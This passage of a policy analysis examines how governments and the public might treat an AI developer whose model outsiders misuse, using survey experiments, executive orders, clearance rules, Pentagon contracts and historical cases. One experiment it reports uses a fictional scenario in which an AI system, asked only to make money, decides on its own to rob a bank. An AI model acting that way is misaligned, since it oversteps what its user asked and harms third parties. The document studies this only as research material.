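*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a misuse attack. Carro and Lagnado recruited people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, an online research service, and had them read about a theft from a fictional bank. In one version, which 81 people judged, a malicious user tells an AI system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank, and it does. The developer's own tests had shown that the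 system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants rated the attacker, the developer and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, and estimated how likely the theft would have been without each of them.

| | Blame | Causal role | Could foresee the harm | Likelihood of the theft without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
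| Attacker | 87.5 | 85.7 | 71.3 | 58.8 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 28.7 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 23.8 |

The attacker got the most blame, but the developer was only about ten points behind. In an earlier version with no developer in the story, 54 people gave the attacker about the same amount of blame, so the developer's share did not come out of the attacker's. People may be quite willing to blame both, which is a problem for the partnership view because it assumes that those who blame the attacker will spare the company.

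Participants also rated the developer as better able to foresee the harm than the man who ordered it, which suggests that advance knowledge counts against a company. They thought the theft fairly likely to happen without this attacker but unlikely without the developer. This weakens the argument that another model would have worked, though nobody had told participants that other models existed.

Another 78 people read a version in which the user asks only for money, the AI decides on its own to rob the bank, and the developer had skipped proper safety tests. They blamed the developer about as much as the first group did. This suggests that a criminal's involvement does little to reduce the blame on a developer that has behaved badly.

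Both of these developers were at fault, however. Nguyen and colleagues tested something closer to the opposite situation. Their 199 American participants, also from Prolific, each acted as jurors in two of four cases. In one case, a scammer who is never found uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In one group, 44 of 52 verdicts assigned the AI company no fault. The researchers had written the case so that the company contributed nothing to the harm, so it is reassuring, but not surprising, that most jurors agreed.

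The same experiment offers evidence on whether jurors make a company pay because it is the only party that can. Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors the rule of joint and several liability and gave them a calculator that showed what each verdict would cost. This raised the share who put any fault on the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When jurors blamed the AI and then learned that the law does not allow this, they often moved some of that blame to the user or the victim. In 71 of 97 such verdicts, the company did not receive all of the reassigned blame.

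A real developer would usually fall between these two cases, with reasonable safeguards that failed. Neither experiment covers that situation, which matters most for this question.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence on a broader range of harms. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. With 1 as most responsible, users averaged about 1.8, developers or deployers about 2.0 and the AI about 2.2. Most of the scenarios were accidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving wrong information about allergies. Only one of the first six involved deliberate large-scale harm, a disinformation campaign, and the researchers did not report its results separately. One group of 97 people then read alarming articles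 about AI, including one on catastrophic risks. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative, but their view of who is responsible for harm changed little. Reading an article is a poor substitute for experiencing a real attack, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that frightening events turn people against developers.

Opinion polls have asked about neighboring questions:

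- ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,976 adults thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees.
- Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) has 59% of 2,000 adults in favor of letting people sue developers or deployers over misleading, illegal or faulty recommendations.
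- The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that 79% of respondents would definitely or probably hold companies liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm.

People in these polls expect a lot of AI companies. But none of the three questions involved an outside attacker, and a person who wants to sue over bad financial advice might feel differently about a company that criminals had tricked. In the first poll, 47% considered it overreach to penalize Anthropic for insisting on limits, while 29% thought it necessary for national security. A developer whose limits had failed could expect less sympathy.

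### From blame to exclusion

On June 4, 2026, two days after the White House released Executive Order 14409, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said at a Washington Post event that he was worried about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing, such as Mythos. He said companies whose models could become weapons had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing", according to Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026).

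A critic of the developers could quote that after any attack. But Michael then described an arrangement in which companies let the government examine such models for 30 days, partly so that it can find weak points in places like electricity grids and public hospitals. He gave credit for agreeing to it to OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic", which his own department had excluded. He was speaking about the new order, not a particular attack, and he might well have been harsher the week after one. Even so, his remarks show that an official can hold developers responsible for misuse and still want to work with them.

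Military Times reports that lawmakers have increasingly warned about foreign adversaries turning AI models against Americans, and that they want developers to build in stronger security. In December 2025, Congress held a hearing on an attack that used Anthropic's Claude. However, National Cyber Director Cairncross opposes overly prescriptive rules.

The government's own use of AI makes it harder to exclude a developer. Michael said that the number of federal employees using AI each month had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in half a year. An agency that bans a supplier has to move its staff to another one and rebuild whatever it had connected to the old model. It would also lose the help of the engineers who know most about the attack while it was trying to stop the next one. Restricting a single model would do less damage, and officials have shown they are willing to do that. Anthropic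 withdrew models after a government order in June 2026.

Replacing a developer is easier than it was, because the Pentagon has brought in all the largest AI companies, and Rescorla judges OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be roughly equal in ability. But the rivals' safeguards are imperfect too. An agency that switched suppliers after the hospital attack would punish the developer without making the next attack much harder, and the new supplier would know that it could be dropped for the same reason.

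## What do clearances, contracts and secrecy involve?

An agency that drops a developer after an attack can move its office work to a rival fairly quickly. Classified work is slower to move, because the rival and its engineers need security clearances. The same requirement limits what the NSA can tell a developer about the people who attacked the hospital.

### Clearing a company

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. A company can't apply for one by itself. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, has to sponsor it and show that a particular piece of work requires the access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the process for the Pentagon and most civilian agencies:

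1. The sponsor sends DCSA a request that names the work and the level of access it needs: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.
2. The company signs a security agreement and fills in a form about its foreign owners, directors, lenders and customers.
3. The company names the people who must get clearances themselves, including the senior executive in charge, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats. Other directors can stay uncleared if the board formally shuts them out of classified matters.
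4. DCSA examines all this and grants or refuses the clearance.
5. A company that wants to keep classified papers or computers on its own premises needs further approval for the rooms, safes and networks.

This usually takes months, so a clearance process begun at the time of the hospital attack would finish too late to help. Officials can grant temporary clearances more quickly, as the FBI did in 2013 for dozens of bank executives so that it could brief them on the attacks that kept knocking their websites offline. A developer can also reach classified users through a company that already has a clearance. As of February 2026, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, and it got there through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

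### Clearing its staff

Employees also need their own clearances, and they can't apply for them independently. The employer nominates people whose work requires access to classified information. Each of them fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives abroad, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers and may interview neighbors and colleagues, and officials then make a decision based on all the information. An employee who is cleared signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life, and the government keeps checking their criminal and financial records.

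A clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. Their job must also require it, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains office software has no right to read an NSA report about Russian hackers. Reading intelligence from intercepted communications usually requires an extra approval and a specially secured room.

### Foreign owners and foreign researchers

A company with foreign owners can still get a facility clearance. It must disclose on DCSA's form any foreign holding of 5% or more in a class of shares, and the remedy depends on how much control the holder has. If a small shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution barring it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign majority owner may have to hand its voting rights to cleared Americans. Foreign investors in frontier developers mostly hold minority stakes. SoftBank of Japan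 owns part of OpenAI, for example, and sovereign wealth funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic.

Foreign staff are a bigger problem for companies that recruit researchers from all over the world. Only American citizens can get an ordinary personnel clearance. A separate set of rules, on exports, treats showing certain technology to a foreign colleague in California as exporting it to that colleague's country. The two sets of rules draw the line in different places:

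| | Classified information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen | Can get a clearance | No license needed |
| Permanent resident | Limited access, in rare cases | No license needed |
| Researcher on a work visa | Limited access, in rare cases | Employer may need a license, depending on nationality |

A developer can't solve this by hiring only citizens, because immigration law generally forbids it unless a law or government contract requires citizenship for the job. So the developer usually has a small cleared group inside a much larger uncleared company.

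Suppose the engineer who best understands how the hospital attackers fooled the model is a Canadian on a work visa. The NSA can tell a cleared colleague which Russian unit was responsible and how it knows, but the colleague can't pass that on. Agencies often get around this by writing a second version without the sources, such as a list of server addresses and a description of the attackers' habits. The engineer can use that version to search the company's accounts. A shortage of clearances would therefore slow cooperation but not stop it.

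### What the Pentagon's contracts buy

Little was publicly known about the Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI until September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototype tools for uses ranging from logistics to combat. They also agreed to advise the Pentagon, which is closer to partnership than an ordinary software sale would be.

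All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon can give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies give feedback on those plans, report how well their models perform and predict what later models will do. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings are classified. Staff from all four companies also take part in simulated crises with military officials.

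The contracts also include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which developers predict the dangers of coming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". A developer might warn, for example, that its next model will probably be able to hack into a hospital without an expert's help. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors.

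Khlaaf is right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. But a developer sees its model before anyone else does, so the Pentagon would miss early information by not asking for its forecasts. It can compare those forecasts with what the NSA and CAISI find when they test the models. If the developer had predicted the hospital break-in, it could say after the attack that the Pentagon had known about the danger too, though it might not be allowed to say so in public.

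The documents show the work growing, but the government has blacked out the descriptions of the added work. An amendment of February 27, 2026 lets OpenAI place engineers with military units, including combatant commands, which run operations. The amendment's "System Oversight" section is entirely redacted, and the documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. Two other documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term.

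The sums were modest at first. The newsletter writer Jack Poulson reports that the Pentagon had committed $2 million of a possible $200 million under OpenAI's frontier AI contract. A separate deal to train US Cyber Command staff on OpenAI's tools was worth $3.5 million.

### Executive Order 14409

A developer doesn't need a Pentagon contract to take part in the arrangements set out in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on June 2, 2026. The order responded to the capabilities of new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, rather than to a particular attack. An earlier draft had a 90-day review before release, which the final order cut to 30 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

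The order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, now called Gold Eagle. AI tools can find flaws faster than people can fix them, so someone has to keep organizations from scanning the same program, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. The White House launched Gold Eagle on July 14, about two weeks late. At that point the White House had not settled which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government had oversold it but that it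 could help organizations decide what to patch first.

The clearinghouse would also hold a list of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to hostile hackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of this risk and notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The law firm Ropes & Gray says a court could later subpoena what a company shares, although a 2015 law on sharing cyber information may give some protection.

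The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for how well a model can hack and to choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know beforehand whether its model will qualify, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria.

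**Early access.** Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", organizations that get it before the public. News reports often describe the review as 30 days before public release, but the partners' access comes in between. If a developer finished a model on March 1, the government could have it until March 31. The partners, perhaps a few banks and security companies, would then use it to find and fix their own weaknesses. The order doesn't limit how long that second stage lasts, so the public might not get the model until May.

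Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The order also promises protection for the developer's intellectual property and rules on confidentiality and insider risk. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* says such protections will be critical to developers who don't want details of their models to spread further, for example through public records requests.

The order's promise not to create a mandatory license was less of a concession than it may appear. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed a license unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

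Others think the arrangement is voluntary in name only. On June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the general launch followed on July 9. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could feel free to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Although the think tank is a critic of the administration, it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, which would not weaken its argument about pressure.

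Section 4 of the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The hospital attackers would be an obvious target if the FBI could reach them. This section addresses misuse more directly than the rest of the order. It focuses on the attacker, as the partnership view would predict, but it doesn't protect the developer. Ropes & Gray warns companies that run AI agents to check what their agents can access, because the section mentions using agents to take data unlawfully.

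### "Deep, proactive partnerships"

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the national-security agencies to "maintain deep, proactive partnerships with industry" so that their staff can have the most advanced models without delay. In this clause, the agencies are partners in the sense that they are customers who want the newest product.

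A later clause is closer to the partnership view. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI. Agencies may share threat intelligence, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, help secure data centers and assist with vetting staff. Help with vetting could be valuable to a developer with hundreds of researchers who will never hold a clearance, since it still needs to know whether any of them works for a foreign intelligence service. But the clause is about protecting AI from theft and distillation, and doesn't mention customers who use a model to attack someone else.

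The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies bars companies from being able to switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that national-security staff depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Breaking Defense describes the message to the industry as "Uncle Sam wants you — unless you're Anthropic", with an exception for the NSA's use of Mythos.

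That exception comes from a waiver, which an agency can grant for up to a year. The memorandum lists sharing threat intelligence as one of the acceptable reasons. In the hospital case, even if the Pentagon had excluded the developer, the NSA could ask for a waiver and keep trading information about the attackers without either side having to settle the larger dispute.

However, the rule against changing systems could delay fixes after an attack. A developer that discovers a serious jailbreak wants to fix it everywhere at once, but it would have to tell the government and get approval before making a material change to a model that national-security staff rely on.

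The memorandum also includes plans for a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom the government could call on when needed. Crowell & Moring asks whether companies that want Pentagon work will be expected to join. An attack would be the obvious time to call on the reserve, and the government would get the engineers' help without a new contract.

### CAISI's testing agreements

A month earlier, in May 2026, CAISI, the civilian testing body, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's priorities. CAISI may test models before and after release, and do research with the companies. Testing after release is useful because people discover many jailbreaks only once a model is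 in wide use.

Meta was not among the five companies, but in June the White House was pressing it to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require public reporting on the testing. CAISI published some findings anyway, until the White House reportedly told it to stop.

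### What the government withholds

The Wall Street Journal reported that instruction on June 9, a week after the executive order, and linked it to growing concern about national security. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He supports the NSA's involvement but argued that outside researchers and companies learn from CAISI's work. For example, CAISI had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide whether to use them.

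The voluntary framework for reviewing models is also secret. A White House official said it was complete by the August 1 deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials presented it at the White House to those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but said they would not publish it. Some smaller companies attended too, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), but Nolan was told that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

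Nolan's sources describe only part of the framework. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defines neither term clearly. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees may have only limited use of it. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although attackers can use them without anyone watching.

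Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the review (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the official index. The framework is a seven-page Word document, another seven pages are a draft executive order, and the remaining 46 are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

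The government gave several grounds for refusing:

- Disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".
- The 2015 law on sharing cyber information forbids the release of some records.
- The names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted.
- The framework and the draft order reflect internal deliberations, legal advice or communications with the president.

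The customer lists are a good reason to withhold some of the names. The case for keeping all seven pages of the framework secret seems weaker, because officials have already described it to several competing companies. No court had ruled on the government's grounds when Bot Mutiny examined the case in early November.

The White House had offered little explanation before the lawsuit. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that it didn't answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy, arguing that the review mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do in cyberattack and defense, which it would keep private anyway. That is a good argument for hiding test results, but it doesn't explain why a developer without access to the framework can't be told when to submit a model.

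### Outside scrutiny

On September 9, 28 groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but argues that the public should know the standards and how the process works. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the job, "where it can be seen and questioned". Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information.

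De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a more detailed proposal, which is hard to dismiss because it lets the government keep its testing methods secret. For decades, the government has published technical limits in export rules, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. Under De Mooy's proposal, it would likewise publish the kinds of AI ability that trigger a review, a firm time limit for reviews, and yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and with what result. Developers could also get written reasons for a decision and appeal against it.

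The lack of such information would matter after an attack. Suppose the model used against the hospital had been through the 30-day review. The NSA might have missed the jailbreak, found it and warned the developer, or never looked for that kind of jailbreak. Each possibility would divide the blame differently, and the public couldn't tell which was true. Officials who had let the model through would have a reason to defend the developer, since criticism of its safeguards would raise questions about their own review. They might equally accuse the company of withholding information from them, which the developer would have trouble disproving if the evidence was classified.

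Congress may have trouble finding out as well. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to a summary by Crowell & Moring. A chief executive called to a hearing on the hospital attack could still discuss the company's own safeguards, but questions about what it had told the NSA, and when, would go through the White House first.

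### Competition

Secrecy favors the companies that already know the rules. A small developer can't plan a launch around a review whose terms it hasn't seen, and Semafor reports concern in the industry that such companies won't volunteer for one. The coalition warns in its letter that the largest developers could shape the rules to suit themselves. Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

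The effect on open-weight developers could be good or bad. They face no review, which lets them release models faster. Yet some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. An attack would probably strengthen that preference, because a hospital choosing a model the following month would want one that somebody had checked.

Early access is valuable to customers too. De Mooy writes that roughly 100 organizations had it, with no published criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can fix its software before criminals get the same model. The names come from developers' customer lists, so it seems to help to be an existing customer of a large developer. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that an administration could give early access to only one political party. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but if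 the list is secret, nobody outside could check.

### A developer's freedom to criticize its customer

Cleared employees can't tell a journalist about classified work they think is wrong, though they can go to an inspector general or to Congress through approved channels. Uncleared colleagues may not know enough to object. The LessWrong post argues that employees have a right to know how the model review works, and that classifying the details keeps most of them from finding out because they lack clearances.

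Commercial interest can keep a company quiet even when the law doesn't require silence. In early 2026, the Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied it. Officials told Axios that the military couldn't be expected to argue with a supplier over individual uses, and one said they were "dead serious" about cutting Anthropic off. A company that watched this dispute might well decide not to ask how the military had used its model.

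Developers do still speak publicly, however. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman told the public that it was "bad news" and explained who had made the request. But this was a mild complaint about a two-week delay. It would be much riskier for a developer to announce, after an attack, that the NSA had tested the model and missed the flaw. Even if it was right, the developer would be accusing the agency whose warnings it needed and whose director would judge its next model.

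## What happened to companies in other industries after outsiders attacked through them?

In five cases since 2001, the outcomes for companies caught up in someone else's attack ranged from ruin to two decades of government contracts. These cases are famous partly because the attacks were so large, so they can't show how often companies benefit or suffer. They do show how officials treated each company, and partly why.

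### Airport screeners after September 11

Before September 11, 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening their passengers, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the standards, as Garvey, then head of the agency, told the 9/11 Commission. Airlines usually hired the contractor that bid lowest. Screeners typically got 15 hours of training, and their starting pay was often lower than at the airport's fast-food restaurants. Government auditors had reported for years that screeners often missed guns and fake bombs in tests.

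All 19 of the September 11 hijackers got through the airport checkpoints. A member of the 9/11 Commission's staff said they "counted on beating a weak system", according to VOA. The system was weak partly because the rules allowed knives with blades under four inches.

Argenbright Security, the largest screening company, had staffed checkpoints at Newark and Washington Dulles, where two of the four hijacked planes took off. Its chief executive argued that box cutters were legal on planes and that screening failures had not led to the attacks, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Argenbright security screening firm departing U.S. airports in disgrace* (2002). His argument did little to help the company, because it already had a bad record. In May 2000 it had agreed to pay more than $1 million after prosecutors alleged that it had hired convicted felons to work at checkpoints in Philadelphia.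 Two months after the attacks, its screeners in Chicago let a man through with knives and a stun gun.

In November 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace the private screeners with federal employees. The government kept more than 70 companies working until then, but not Argenbright, which had worked at 40% of American airports before the attacks. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta first said the company could continue its current work but would get no new contracts. A week later, his department wanted it out of airport security altogether, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. wants to replace Argenbright at all airports*. By the end of April 2002, Argenbright had almost no airports left.

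The airlines had chosen the screeners and kept their pay low. But unlike a screening contractor, they were essential to the country, and Congress gave them a $15 billion aid package and limited their liability for the attacks. Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, complained to the 9/11 Commission that the new laws let those who had failed on September 11 escape responsibility.

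Private companies kept screening passengers at a few pilot airports under TSA supervision, as Government Executive's *Private airport security firms could get back in screening business* (2003) describes. The law let other airports apply to use private screeners from November 2004. Companies in the TSA's *Screening Partnership Program* still screen passengers at some airports, but they must follow the agency's procedures.

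Argenbright's treatment is a better guide than the federal takeover to what might happen to an AI developer. Officials singled out one company with a bad record and kept its competitors, and they could do the same to a developer. The takeover is a poor guide because the government could hire and train some 30,000 screeners within a year, but it couldn't produce a frontier model that way.

### BioPort after the anthrax letters

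That same autumn, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 ill. BioPort, a Michigan company, had the only American license to make an anthrax vaccine. Nobody had used its product in the attack. In 2008, prosecutors named Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had recently killed himself, as the sole culprit, although a later scientific review cast doubt on that conclusion, according to *2001 anthrax attacks on the United States*.

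The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had blocked BioPort's shipments since 1998 because of poor quality control. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company $24.1 million in relief, cut the number of doses it had to deliver and raised the price from $4.36 to $10.36 a dose, according to Salon's *The anthrax vaccine scandal* (2001). The Washington Examiner's *Costly program with a shady past* reports that in August 2001, two undersecretaries of defense recommended using the vaccine as little as possible.

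The letters made the vaccine urgent. An unnamed official told Salon in October that political pressure was doing more than better quality control to speed up approval. The FDA approved the renovated factory on December 27 and cleared the last obstacle to routine distribution on January 31. FDA (2002) said the agency had worked as quickly as possible while making sure the vaccine met high standards. The Pentagon restarted its vaccination program in June 2002.

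The government could have taken over BioPort's vaccine production, as it took over airport screening. At a Senate hearing in October 2001, Senator Tim Hutchinson said that contracting with a private firm for vaccines was misguided and that "the private sector has failed us terribly" (Hogan 2002, *A Biodefense Boondoggle*). The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, also wanted a federal agency to oversee the vaccine supply. But a new vaccine factory takes years to build and license, and BioPort already had a factory and millions of doses in storage.

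The attack also brought in money. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy treatments and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. BioPort, by then part of a new company called Emergent BioSolutions, sold $81 million worth of the vaccine that year and $148 million in 2006, according to Emergent's *Form 10-K*. In 2005, the company agreed to supply five million doses for civilians for $123 million, or almost $25 a dose.

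The government tried to find a supplier of anthrax vaccine other than Emergent. It gave a rival, VaxGen, an $877 million contract for 75 million doses of a newer vaccine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Vaccine Costs High, Yet Uncertainties Are Many*. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* reports that Emergent's lobbyists argued that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver, and that Emergent might stop making its own vaccine if the government didn't buy it for civilians. An additive meant to strengthen VaxGen's vaccine also turned out to weaken it. The government canceled the contract and continued to buy from Emergent. VaxGen had spent about $175 million of its own money, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

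Emergent's quality problems did not end its relationship with the government. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) reports that the company's anthrax vaccine had taken up almost half the budget of the national medical stockpile over the previous decade. During the pandemic, the government hired Emergent to make Covid vaccines despite what the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis called "a history of serious deficiencies". Nearly 400 million doses had to be discarded.

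BioPort is the best example of a company that benefited from an attack, but BioPort sold only the remedy, while an AI developer may also sell the tool that the attackers used. Officials might still buy the developer's remedy, but they would have more reason to resent having to buy it.

### A law for companies that sell protection

After September 11, if a bomb got past a detector, victims might sue the manufacturer for more than the company was worth, so its safest decision could be not to sell the detector. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging such companies from selling their products, as Mondaq's *The SAFETY Act* explains.

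A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's criteria, listed in its *Safety Act Legislation* (2002), include whether the technology is useful and effective, whether it is ready for immediate use, and whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large risk of liability. If the department approves the technology, the company gets one of two main levels of protection.

**Designation** caps what the seller can owe after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. If the department requires $50 million of insurance for the bomb detector and an attack causes $2 billion in damage, the seller owes at most $50 million, even if a jury finds that the detector was badly made. According to DHS's *Benefits To Your Company*, victims can sue only in federal court and can't win punitive damages. They also can't make one defendant pay the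 others' share of losses such as pain and suffering.

**Certification** adds the government contractor defense, which courts developed for companies that built military equipment to the government's specifications. A certified seller can usually defeat the lawsuit altogether unless it deceived the department when it applied. No court had tested these protections by late 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, invoked the act because it had hired a certified security company. MGM agreed to settle for up to $800 million before a court ruled on that claim.

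The act made approval valuable because an approved company could sell at lower risk than a competitor without it. A lawyer quoted in American City & County's *Anti-Terrorism Contractors Get Liability Relief* called approval "a big carrot" and advised government buyers to mention it when they asked for bids. In 2006, BioPort's vaccine became the first to get both levels of protection, according to Emergent BioSolutions' *2006 Annual Report*. The attacks of 2001 had thus given the company a large customer, a dedicated budget and protection against lawsuits.

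An AI developer could get only part of this under existing law. The act protects technology deployed against terrorism, so a model that a hospital uses to defend its network might qualify. It would not protect the developer from lawsuits over the general model that attackers used to break in. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to decide that the attack was terrorism. The legal definition doesn't require a political motive, but it does require a method intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The theft of one hospital's records might not meet that definition.

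### Google and the NSA

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. One of their main goals was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google found that the hackers had also attacked at least 20 other large companies, and it began warning them.

Google's engineers traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan and broke into it, according to a former senior intelligence official cited in *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014). Google shared what it found there with American agencies. Officials worried that accusing China would damage relations, but on January 12, 2010, Google itself announced the attack and threatened to leave the Chinese market. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton publicly asked China for an explanation that night.

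The NSA's general counsel began drafting a cooperative research agreement with Google the same day, according to Harris. Under such an agreement, a company and an agency develop something together, and the agency can cover the costs but doesn't pay the company. Officials told Harris that Google would provide information about traffic on its networks and the NSA would tell it about foreign hackers. The agency could also look for flaws in Google's hardware and software. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, got a temporary clearance to attend a classified briefing, where he was told that a unit of the Chinese army was behind the attack.

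Nakashima (2010), in *Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, reports that Google asked the agency for help soon after the attack, and that the two sides negotiated for weeks because the arrangement was so sensitive. Her sources said that the NSA would not see users' searches or emails, and that this was Google's first formal agreement to share information with the agency. Google already had to hand over some users' data under Prism, the NSA's surveillance program, but it was now sharing information by choice and getting some back.

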